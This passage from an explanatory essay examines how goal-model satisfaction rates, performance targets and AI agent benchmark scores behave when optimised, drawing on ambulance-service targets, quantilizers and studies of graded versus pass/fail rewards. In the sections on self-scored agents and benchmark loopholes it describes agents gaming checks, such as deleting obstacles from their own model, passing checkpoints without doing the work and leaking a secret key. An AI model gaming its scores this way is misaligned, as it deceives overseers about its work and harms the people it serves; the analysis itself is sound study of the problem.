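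The results for speed are more convincing. For the Brussels model, computing the top goal's rate took less than a second, and simulating a million samples took less than five seconds. Checking every obstacle and every pair took about a second, sets of three took three seconds, and sets of four took 30. The search for countermeasures was slower, at two minutes, and ten more countermeasures would raise that to about 34 hours. Cailliau suggests genetic algorithms and other search methods that don't try every combination.

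### A 110-tonne yoke

The only industrial case in the evaluation comes from IBA, which makes proton-therapy equipment. To maintain one of its particle accelerators, workers must lift the upper half of a yoke that weighs more than 110 tonnes. Cailliau and two IBA employees started with 220 general safety goals from a manual that classifies workplace injuries. They removed everything irrelevant to the lifting system, such as transport accidents, and were left with 22 goals and 43 obstacles.

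IBA's engineers rated the likelihood of each risk from A (frequent) to F (incredible). Cailliau converted these letters into probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.000001, each a tenth of the one before. The computed rate for avoiding injury was 91.46%, while the required rate was 99.99%. Any one of twelve obstacles was enough to miss the target. The letters are crude, but even if every probability were ten times smaller, the rate would still be only about 99.1%.

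The meaning of 91.46% is less clear, because Cailliau doesn't say what counts as one case. If each case is one lift, the model predicts an injury about once in every 12 lifts. The company would certainly have noticed injuries that frequent. Once the model included the existing safeguards, the company's incident reports could have been used to test it.

The single top goal also counts all injuries equally, so a worker who hurts a hand while moving a 20-kilogram pillar and one who is crushed by the yoke each count as one failure. Cailliau recognises this limitation. He reports that some obstacles he identified as critical using his method were in the middle category of IBA's risk matrix because they caused only minor injuries. Earlier in the same study, however, he writes that all of them were intolerable under the matrix. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing separate goals for minor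 and severe injuries, each with its own required rate.

IBA's engineers proposed 32 countermeasures, but Cailliau could not use his selection method on them. Its search needs the separate effect of each countermeasure, and the company reassesses a risk only after adding all the planned ones. He suspected that some of the 32 were redundant, which the search could have shown. The case therefore supports using obstacle analysis to find risks, but provides no evidence about using it to choose among countermeasures.

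### Has anyone compared a prediction with a measurement?

None of the three case studies in the thesis gives a measured rate for a top goal alongside the computed one. The Brussels study comes closest. Using his own estimates, Cailliau calculated that without countermeasures, 6.20% of incidents would go ideally. He writes that this agrees with the observed rate but doesn't give that rate or say how it was observed. The carpooling study had no records to compare with.

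An ambulance service that records its arrival times could properly compare predicted and actual rates without difficulty. It would need about 2,500 incidents to measure a rate near 93% to within one percentage point. Brussels has that many in less than nine days, though a fair test would have to include different seasons. Since the method is meant for choosing countermeasures, the best test would be to predict the effect of one, introduce it and measure the rate again.

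We also don't know how well the method works for other people. Cailliau and his colleagues acted as the analysts themselves, and he calls for studies with other analysts. He leaves open how easily risk analysts would choose countermeasures with his tools or interpret his two measures of uncertainty. He also hasn't compared the cost of training and model-building with that of other methods. IBA's engineers did confirm that prioritizing risks and choosing countermeasures are major problems for them, so there is a need for such a method.

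### Related work by other groups

Mehrdad Sabetzadeh and colleagues have used KAOS models with probabilities for technology qualification, in which experts judge whether a new technology is reliable enough to use. As Cailliau describes their method, the experts give each leaf obstacle a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. A simulation then produces a distribution for the top goal. The method sets no required rate, so it can't rank obstacles by how far they push a goal below that rate. Cailliau also questions whether its combination rules are always correct, because the method doesn't define goals in terms of a system's behaviour.

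Robyn Lutz and colleagues have applied quantitative goal models to the design of molecular systems, where many copies of a part do the same job and some of them can fail. They introduced a refinement in which the parent goal needs only a certain number of its subgoals to be satisfied. Cailliau points out that this isn't a probabilistic refinement, but the same idea would be useful in one. If a goal needs eight of ten independent parts and each works 90% of the time, the goal is satisfied 93% of the time. With an ordinary AND-refinement, which requires all ten, it would be satisfied 35% of the time.

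In technology qualification, experts have to make their estimates before anyone has long experience with the technology, so they can't yet check the estimates against records. They could check them a few years later if they kept the original model and the operators recorded failures using the same definitions.

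## What does each kind of objective reward when it is optimised?

Letier, van Lamsweerde and Cailliau devised satisfaction rates to assess a fixed design. The failures that engineers count come from traffic jams, broken devices and other events that nobody chose. A manager or a piece of software that has to raise the rate will look for whichever plan gives the highest number. That plan may get more ambulances to patients in time, but it may also abandon the callers who are hardest to reach or change which calls count.

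The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem after Britain tried to control inflation through money-supply targets in the 1980s. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains his law's prediction that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, because those who produce the data change their behaviour.

### Five objectives and two plans

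Suppose an ambulance service with a 14-minute limit receives 100 calls, 95 from a town and five from remote villages. It can follow either of two plans:

- Plan X reaches all 95 town callers in time and never sends anyone to the villages.
- Plan Y reaches 94 town callers in time. The other town caller and the five villagers each wait 16 minutes.

Plan X does slightly better in the town because its ambulances are never away in a village when a town caller needs one. Most people would still choose Y, because it sends help to five people who would otherwise get none and delays six callers by only two minutes. The table compares the plans under five objectives.

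| Objective | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail: every call in time | fails | fails | neither |
| Required rate: at least 95% in time | 95%, passes | 94%, fails | X |
| Highest possible rate | 95% | 94% | X |
| Weighted average: half for arriving in time, half for arriving at all | 95% | 97% | Y |
| Hard constraint: everyone reached within 20 minutes, then the highest rate | excluded | 94% | Y |

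The first objective, the original KAOS reading of a goal, doesn't distinguish between the two plans. After the first late arrival, it also gives the service no reason to reach anyone else in time.

Whether the objective is to reach a required rate or the highest possible rate, a villager who waits 16 minutes counts the same as one who waits for ever. If an ambulance can't reach the village within 14 minutes, sending it there doesn't raise the rate, and may lower it by making the ambulance late for a call in the town. Once the service has reached 95%, it can stop looking for improvements if it only has to meet the required rate, but not if it has to maximise the rate.

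Y has the higher weighted average because it reaches everyone eventually. X would score higher if arriving in time had more than five-sixths of the weight. The hard constraint excludes X whatever the weights, but somebody has to set the limit sensibly. With a limit of 15 minutes instead of 20, neither plan would be acceptable and the service would need another rule for choosing between them.

Cailliau's 2018 definition, which takes the lowest probability in any state, gives X a satisfaction rate of zero because a villager has no chance of a timely ambulance. It also gives Y zero, since all five villagers wait longer than 14 minutes. If the limit were 16 minutes, Y would score 1 and X would still score zero. The definition shows when a group is neglected but, like an ordinary rate, does not measure how late the ambulances are.

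### Choosing whom to fail

A 95% standard allows five failures in every 100 calls but doesn't specify whose calls may fail. An engineer assessing a design treats the five failures as an allowance for bad luck. An agent trying to meet the standard with the fewest ambulance hours can deliberately fail the calls that take longest. If a village call occupies an ambulance for three hours and a town call for one, giving up five village calls frees 15 hours, while giving up five town calls frees five. The agent then saves the most time by failing the same villages every time, so their calls are certain to fail, rather than every call having a 5% risk.

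Planners can set a separate required rate for each area, and plan X would then fail in the villages. But the service could still choose whom to fail within each area, such as people who call at night. Planners could keep dividing the calls into smaller groups, but the rates would soon become unreliable. With five village calls, a single late ambulance lowers the rate to 80%.

### Offsetting a safety failure

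A weighted average lets an agent make up for failure at one subgoal with success at another, which is reasonable if the people affected would accept the exchange. It is dangerous when one of the subgoals is about safety. Take the flood alarm in a mine, and suppose that warning the miners has 60% of the weight and avoiding false alarms has 40%:

- A sensitive setting warns the miners in 99.9% of floods and causes no false alarm on 90% of shifts. It scores 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.959.
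- A less sensitive setting warns them in 95% of floods and causes no false alarm on 99% of shifts. It scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.966.

An agent that maximises the average of the two scores will choose the less sensitive setting, although it misses 50 times as many floods. Multiplying the scores or judging each setting by its lower score leads to the same choice. The most reliable remedy is to set a separate limit on missed alarms, as Letier and van Lamsweerde did for their alarm in 2004. The agent can then reduce false alarms only as far as that limit allows.

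Scores that combine many targets have the same weakness. In the early 2000s, the English health service rated each of its organisations, known as trusts, from zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. They cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult critical care.

A subgoal that nobody measures effectively has a weight of zero. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

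### An agent that keeps its own score

An agent scored by its own goal model can also raise its score by deleting obstacles from the model. For example, removing traffic jams and breakdowns from the 2013 ambulance model raises the computed rate from 92.8% to 95.1%, which meets the standard even though the ambulances are as late as before. An agent rewarded for the computed rate has a reason to do this, unlike engineers who want to know the true rate. The obvious safeguard is for someone other than the agent to measure the arrival times.

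### England's eight-minute target

The history of England's ambulance trusts is a useful test of these arguments because the trusts recorded the response times they were judged by. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes the system. By March 2001, each trust had to reach 75% of its category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. It also had to reach 95% of them within 14 minutes, or 19 if the trust was rural.

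The eight-minute target had little effect until ambulance trusts joined the star ratings in 2002. From then on, a trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls within eight minutes could expect zero stars, bad publicity and a threat to its chief executive's job. Three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without star ratings, and each reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

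Trusts did not improve in the same way on less urgent calls, where they were under less pressure. No star-rating target required them to reach these calls within eight minutes, and only one trust reached 75% of them that quickly in any of the five years. A minor target required trusts to reach 95% of them within 14 or 19 minutes, and the number of trusts meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04. We would expect this if trusts moved ambulances to the calls that counted most towards their ratings, although rising demand could also have contributed.

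Some of the improvement existed only in the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's watchdog at the time, plotted the number of calls each trust recorded at each response time. Normally the numbers decline unevenly, with no break at eight minutes. But some trusts had a bulge or spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. To test for this, the Commission fitted a regression to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number in the following minute, and compared the prediction with the number recorded.

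The Commission concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times. One trust had a spike at every minute because its staff rounded times when entering them by hand, so not every spike was evidence of cheating. *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (Public Finance, 2003) reports that the alterations raised recorded performance by 2% to 6%. Bevan and Hamblin compare this with improvements of up to 20% since 1999 and conclude that much of the progress was real.

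It is harder to tell how much trusts gained by classifying calls differently. Suppose a trust reaches 70 of 100 category A calls in time. If it moves seven of the late ones to a less urgent category, its score rises to 70 of 93, or 75.3%, which meets the target. The share of emergency calls that trusts put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, the Department of Health reported that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately, and that some organisations had changed a call's category after the job was done.

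The evidence is weaker for the behaviour most like plan X. Bevan and Hamblin report allegations that some trusts moved ambulances to densely populated areas at the expense of rural patients. The second target limited how many callers a trust could leave waiting, but it applied to the trust as a whole, so a trust could have met it while always failing the same 5% of callers.

Nobody could have discovered any of this from the published rates alone. Bevan and Hood argue that when a target has been met, the people at the centre can't tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured services have suffered, whether the purpose of the target has been lost or whether somebody has altered the data. They had no systematic audit to help them. Between April 2005 and July 2006, control-room staff in Wiltshire manually changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls, although the Commission had already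 identified that trust as one of the worst offenders. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also measuring how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but that rate did not, auditors would know to look more closely.

### Means and percentiles instead of a cut-off

By 2015, the eight-minute limit applied to almost half of all emergency calls. In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) write that cardiac arrests make up only 0.6% of calls, and that the available evidence shows no clinical benefit for other patients from arriving within eight minutes. The limit nevertheless influenced how services sent out vehicles. The habits Turner (2017) lists include dispatching before anyone knew what the problem was, sending several vehicles to one patient, and sending a fast-response car to "stop the clock" while the patient still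 had a long wait for transport. Even so, services were missing the target for the most urgent calls. In May 2017, only one of the eight services still using it reached 75% (NHS England, 2017).

In July 2017, NHS England replaced its target for the share of calls responded to within eight minutes with targets for the average response time and the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten callers get a response. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) quotes its medical director, Bruce Keogh, as promising an end to the culture of "hitting the target but missing the point". For the most urgent calls, the average must be no more than seven minutes and the 90th percentile no more than 15.

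A 90th percentile of 15 minutes is the same standard as 90% of calls within 15 minutes, so half of the new system is still a required rate. The practical difference is that services report the percentile time instead of a percentage. If the slowest tenth of calls starts at 40 minutes instead of 16, the percentage within 15 minutes may not change, but the published percentile will. Turner and colleagues recommended reporting times partly because the old percentage did not show what happened after eight minutes.

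The average takes every response into account, and a response time of 8 minutes 1 second affects it almost the same as one of 7 minutes 59 seconds. This removes the reason to alter a time by a few seconds, but a service can still lower the average by choosing to make some patients wait longer. Suppose it moves an ambulance from the villages to the town, which saves one minute on each of the 95 town calls and adds 15 minutes to each of the five village calls. The average falls by 12 seconds.

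Plan X could look better than Y under the new standards. If every ambulance that arrives in time takes eight minutes, X averages 8.0 minutes and Y averages 8.5, because callers who never get an ambulance have no response time to include. Counting each of those callers as a four-hour wait would raise X's average to 19.6 minutes. A year later, NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) added a count of calls that waited more than two or three times the 90th-percentile standard. That count would reveal the problem with plan X if it included callers who never got an ambulance.

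It is hard to say whether the change worked. The best evidence concerns an earlier part of the programme, which gave call handlers more time to assess most calls before the clock started. Turner and colleagues compared services with and without the extra time and estimated that it could free about 10,000 vehicles a week across England to respond to other calls. This supports the claim that the old clock wasted vehicles, but it doesn't test targets based on averages against targets based on percentages.

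Three services tried the new call categories without a comparison group, and Turner and colleagues write that they can't say whether the new model is better or worse. They also couldn't assess its effects on patients' health in any detail. The 2018 review found that the new standards had made very little difference to most callers, and that rural areas were not generally at a disadvantage in how soon the first vehicle arrived. It also found that services were sending fewer vehicles per call, which suggests that they had less need to stop the clock, though the extra assessment time could also explain the drop.

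The Nuffield Trust reports in *Ambulance response times*, updated in June 2025, that ambulance services had consistently missed the new targets since early 2021. Hearnshaw (2026) reports in *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report* that response times rose slightly in March 2026 but were still getting shorter over the longer term. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (AES0028)* that the 2017 programme had somewhat improved how services are evaluated, but that response times still dominated at the expense of quality and outcomes.

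### Does a cap limit over-optimisation?

Required rates have an apparent advantage over the highest possible rate because they stop rewarding improvement once they are met. Going from 95% to 99.9% might require closing roads to other traffic or taking staff from hospitals, and a service that gains nothing above 95% has no reason to do either. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

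The English trusts provide some evidence that people behave this way. Bevan and Hood conclude from the results that trusts sought to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. They also mention a saying about Soviet factories, that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%, because next year's plan will depend on this year's output. But the best English trust reached 87% of category A calls in time in 2000–01 and 88% in 2004–05, so at least the top result did not fall towards 75%. The cap also did not discourage trusts from altering records, since a trust just below the target had the most to gain from doing so.

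The argument for a cap is weaker if an agent is uncertain whether it will reach the target. Suppose it tries to maximise the probability of reaching at least 95 of the next 100 callers in time, and that each call has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 95%, the agent has only a 62% chance of reaching its target. Raising the per-call chance to 97% increases this to 92%, and raising it to 99% increases it to 99.95%. The agent therefore has a reason to go far beyond the 95% target, and no amount of extra effort will make success certain.

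Nick Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an AI system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The system can never be certain that it has made enough, so it always has some reason to continue.

In practice, the gains soon become tiny, and an ambulance service would stop when they were no longer worth the money. A software agent will do so only if its objective counts the costs, including those to other people. Designers can instead give it a stopping rule, such as accepting the first plan with at least a 90% chance of reaching the target. In the example, a plan with a 97% chance per call would be enough. However, this rule relies on the agent's own estimate, which can be too high if its model leaves out obstacles.

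Such a rule also doesn't exclude harmful plans. The agent no longer needs to search for an extreme plan, but it may accept one if it finds it first. Plan X, for example, would pass a 95% standard.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with ordinary plans, such as those experienced dispatchers would draw up, and the probability that a dispatcher would choose each one. It ranks the plans by their predicted results and picks at random from the best 10%, or some other fraction q, using the same relative probabilities.

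This limits how often it can choose a harmful plan. Suppose that one in every 1,000 plans drawn up by dispatchers abandons the villages. Even if all of these are in the best 10%, they make up only 1% of that group, so the quantilizer chooses one at most once in 100 times. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan would choose one every time if it came out on top. The same reasoning gives a limit for any kind of harm:

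expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the ordinary plans ÷ q

A smaller q usually gives better predicted results but weaker protection. With q at 10%, a harmful plan can become at most ten times as likely as it was among the dispatchers, and with q at 1%, at most 100 times as likely. This protection also rules out any plan that no dispatcher would think of, even if it would save lives.

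The limit is useful only if harmful plans are rare to begin with. If one in 20 dispatchers would abandon the villages, a quantilizer with q at 10% could abandon them half the time. The allegations about rural ambulances suggest that managers under pressure to meet a target may produce harmful plans more often, so designers would do better to collect the ordinary plans before anyone introduces the target.

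Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. If the quantilizer makes three separate choices, each from the best 10%, a harmful combination can be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as when the dispatchers choose. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose one plan for the whole period, but then it can't adjust when an ambulance breaks down.

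## What do AI agents show about partial credit?

Software agents built on language models now process refunds, fill in audit worksheets and write programs. Their developers choose between pass/fail and graded objectives both when they measure an agent and when they train it. Several recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give both a pass/fail score and partial credit for the same attempts. Some researchers have trained the same model separately with pass/fail and graded rewards.

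### A tree of requirements scored by averages

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It divided each paper's results into a tree of requirements, much as KAOS refines a goal, until an expert could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Meeting all the requirements below a node is enough to meet the node, as in a complete AND-refinement. A language model marks each leaf as pass or fail, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The weights reflect a requirement's importance, regardless of its difficulty.

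In a goal model, engineers would instead multiply the success rates of successive steps. Suppose that replicating one result has three equally weighted requirements: the code is written, it runs, and its output matches the paper. Suppose also that in ten attempts, an agent writes the code nine times, gets it to run in seven of those nine, and matches the paper in three of those seven.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
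|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 3 | 0.63 |
| Product of the three overall rates | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Product of the rates at each step | 9/10 × 7/9 × 3/7 | 0.30 |

The agent replicated the result in three attempts out of ten. The average is twice as high because it includes partial credit for the six attempts that stopped along the way. Multiplying the overall rates gives too low a figure because an attempt without any code fails all three requirements, so the same failure is counted three times. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each rate is calculated from the attempts that passed the previous step, just as the ambulance model's 95.7% for the drive is calculated from mobilised ambulances.

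The average has the technical advantage of needing no assumption about how the failures are related, because averaging over requirements and then over attempts gives the same number as averaging in the reverse order. But it can't show whether an agent finished anything. An agent that always wrote working code but never matched the paper's results would still score 0.67.

Replication means matching a paper's results, but Starace and colleagues also included leaves for written code and completed runs so that scores would improve gradually as agents got better. This mattered in early 2025, when the best agent scored only 21.0% even with partial credit. Scores for partial work were a poor guide to overall scores, though. On a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4%, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48.

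### Half the credit for a fifth of the tasks

The difference between the two kinds of score is easiest to see on long tasks. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, give agents 108 jobs on a desktop computer, such as claiming travel expenses or editing a video. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. An average of 27 checkpoints per job determines the partial score, and an agent completes a job only if it gets everything right. These were the best results for three agents in June 2026:

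| Agent | Jobs completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.8 has a partial score of 54.8%. Completed jobs contribute 20.6 points, and the other 34.2 come from the 79.4% of jobs that it left incomplete, so it earned about 43% of the credit on an average incomplete job. Most of these jobs were therefore far from complete, and the score does not indicate that the agent usually makes just one or two slips.

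The product rule fails badly here because successes and failures come in clusters. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete fewer than one job in ten million. But an agent that misunderstands one job early on misses many of its checkpoints together, while on another job it meets them all.

In the expenses job, an email can arrive while the agent is filling in the claim and change what the claim should contain. An agent that doesn't check for new email may fill in most of the form correctly and still submit the wrong claim. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. None of the models in the comparison completed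 any of the longest jobs, which take a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high.

Partial credit can also change which agent looks better. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed about six fewer of the 108 jobs. That might not matter to somebody who has to finish every incomplete job by hand, if half a job saves half the work, but somebody who can use only finished jobs would prefer Opus 4.7. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% completion and a partial score of 53.3% for its developers' largest model. Its completion rate is a little higher than Opus 4.8's and its partial score a little lower, and the gap between the two measures is about as wide.

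### When nearly all the credit is still not enough

Partial scores are much higher on shorter and more routine work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 audit worksheets for invented companies. Several of the researchers work for an audit company, and auditors wrote or checked the answers. Each worksheet has about ten checks and passes only if the agent meets all of them. The table's third column shows what the product rule would predict for ten independent checks.

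| Model | Partial score | Partial score to the 10th power | Worksheets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 65% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.8% | 59% | 65.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% | 39% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.9% | 27% | 27.5% |

The prediction is close but slightly too low for all four models, which usually happens when every part is necessary and the calculation assumes the parts are independent. Failed worksheets, unlike failed desktop jobs, usually contain one or two mistakes in otherwise good work.

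These slips matter to an auditor. Some agents added a figure to a table without noticing that it was then included in the column total. Others checked payments against a report written by the client instead of the bank statement. Although the best model's partial score was 96%, nearly a third of its worksheets contained at least one error. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones, so a quick look isn't enough. The true share may be higher, because the checks cover only a sample of each worksheet.

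The last few points of partial credit therefore raise the pass rate far more than the first few. When Opus 5.5 reviewed and corrected worksheets that already contained errors, its partial score rose from 87.3% to 94.6%, while the share of worksheets that passed more than doubled, from 28.9% to 62.2%. Judged by partial credit alone, the review step would have seemed barely worth doing.

Partial credit is more helpful than a pass/fail score for comparing weak agents. If two agents complete no tasks, a pass/fail score can't show that one gets much further than the other. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranks models by the share of criteria they meet, because this separates models that complete most of a task from models that fail outright. It also reports how often a model meets all the criteria.

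### Checkpoints that an agent can pass without doing the work

A graded score needs more checks than a pass/fail score, and each check can have a loophole. *OSWorld 2.0* describes looking for loopholes by hand, having a coding agent write tests to exploit them, and studying what agents did in trial runs. In one example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the software checks only which places the route passes through, so an agent could earn the credit with a driving route. The paper also describes looking for checks so rigid that they reject good work because of harmless formatting differences.

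In *PaperBench*, an agent could have typed the paper's published numbers into its output files. To prevent this, the researchers copied the agent's code to a new machine and ran it again before grading. They also searched the records of 646 runs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code. They found ten cases and gave those runs a score of zero.

Even a complete set of checkpoints can miss harm that an agent causes. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* uploaded a project to a code-sharing site, but one of the files contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately from the score, so an agent can't make up for a leaked key by meeting other checkpoints.

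### Succeeding every time

All the scores so far are averages over single attempts. A company that lets an agent handle refunds also wants to know whether it will handle the same request correctly each time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency, called pass^k. Its agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A conversation succeeds only if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received the necessary information.

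They repeat each task several times. The share of successful trials is then a satisfaction rate for that task, in the 2013 sense of a share of cases. Pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds in k trials out of k, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n, so the formula gives the share of those picks that contain only successes. For example, an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials of a task has a pass^2 of 28/45, or about 0.62.

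The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose agent A always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. Both succeed in 60% of single trials, but A's pass^8 is still 60%, while B's is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. A company could give A the six tasks it always completes and keep people on the other four, but someone would have to check all of B's work.

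The best agent in 2024, based on GPT-4o, was between these extremes. It succeeded at about 61% of shop tasks in a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails. This is stricter than an average but less strict than Cailliau's 2018 definition, under which one impossible task would reduce the score to zero.

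Programmers often use a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits tasks where somebody can test all k programs and keep one that works. It makes little sense for refunds, because an agent that tries five times may pay the customer five times.

### How reliable are current agents?

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and several universities, ran 20 trials of each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each task has several checks, and its score is the product of their results. This resembles the product rule of goal models, but it doesn't require the assumption that failures are independent, because each check scores 1 or 0 in a single trial and the product is 1 only when every check passes.

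| Model | Succeeds in one trial | Succeeds in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points in a single trial and by 30 points over 20 trials. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so it seems able to do nearly all of them, but it can do only one in nine dependably. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides the repeated-trial score by the single-trial score to separate consistency from ability. The ratios for the three models are 0.71, 0.31 and 0.21.

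The drop also depends on the tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of requests to other software. Over five trials, the strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points, while the small model GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. On the audit worksheets, Opus 5.5 fell from 69.2% in one trial to 44.4% in all eight.

A high pass^k can still be weak evidence that an agent meets a required satisfaction rate. An agent with an 86% chance of handling a certain kind of refund will succeed 20 times in a row about one time in 20. A company that requires 95% would need to see 59 successes in a row to rule out a lower rate with the usual 95% confidence. Few benchmarks repeat a task that often, so benchmark results are more useful for identifying unreliable agents than for confirming that an agent is reliable enough.

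Errors in the tasks also affect the measure, since a good agent may always fail a task with a wrong answer key. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Because pass^k is an average, it may also stay the same when an update repairs one task and breaks another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change.

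Rabanser and colleagues also used another measure of consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's trials that succeed. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it can be used only alongside the success rate. They combined consistency with measures of how well agents cope with disturbances and predict their own failures. For 15 models released over about two years, they found only small improvements in the combined score, despite large gains in accuracy.

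They left safety out of that combined score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average, so they treated any decline in safety as breaking a hard constraint. Letier and van Lamsweerde set a separate limit on missed flood alarms for the same reason.

### Why a pass/fail reward is hard to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a program tries a task, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. To teach a language model to write code this way, researchers often have it write several solutions to the same problem, then run each one against a set of tests to determine its reward. Training then makes solutions with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

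If all the solutions get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a pass/fail reward, this happens whenever all of them fail. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem and writes 16 solutions. The chance that all 16 fail is 85%. If the model's chance of solving the problem is 0.1%, the chance that all 16 fail rises to 98%, and nearly all the computing time is wasted.

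Li, Ko and colleagues trained small models on business tasks with a pass/fail reward, and their results fit this explanation. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 19.9% of the shop tasks before training and 41.9% after. On the car insurance tasks, it rose only from 0.7% to 4.7%. The insurance tasks may also be harder to learn, so the comparison doesn't prove the explanation.

An obvious remedy is to reward each solution by the share of tests it passes. A solution that passes six of ten tests then earns a higher reward than one that passes three, so the model can learn from the difference even if neither is correct.

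### All tests passed against the share passed

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy by training each model twice on the same 3,521 programming problems, once with a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, and once with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Everything else stayed the same, including the 16 solutions per problem and the 768 training steps. They then tested both versions of each model on 403 new problems, counting a problem as solved only if a solution passed all its tests.

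| Model and training method | One try, pass/fail reward | One try, graded reward | 16 tries, pass/fail reward | 16 tries, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

GRPO and RLOO are two ways of comparing a solution with the others in its group. With one try per problem, the choice between graded and pass/fail rewards made almost no difference, except that Qwen3-4B did better with pass/fail. With 16 tries, the pass/fail reward scored 1.7 to 2.3 points higher in all four comparisons. That gap is only seven to nine problems out of 403, so the safest conclusion is that the graded reward did not help in the end.

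Under GRPO, the first model initially learned faster with the graded reward than with the pass/fail reward, but the pass/fail version caught up. For 97% of the training problems, either both trained versions could solve the problem or neither could. The graded-reward version could solve only 45 problems that the pass/fail version couldn't, and the pass/fail version could solve only 52 that the graded-reward version couldn't.

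Li, Liu and colleagues also tried using the graded reward for the first third of training and pass/fail for the rest. The result was 40.6% with one try and 57.8% with 16, practically the same as with pass/fail throughout. Giving more weight to difficult tests didn't help either.

### Which failed solutions earn the most credit?

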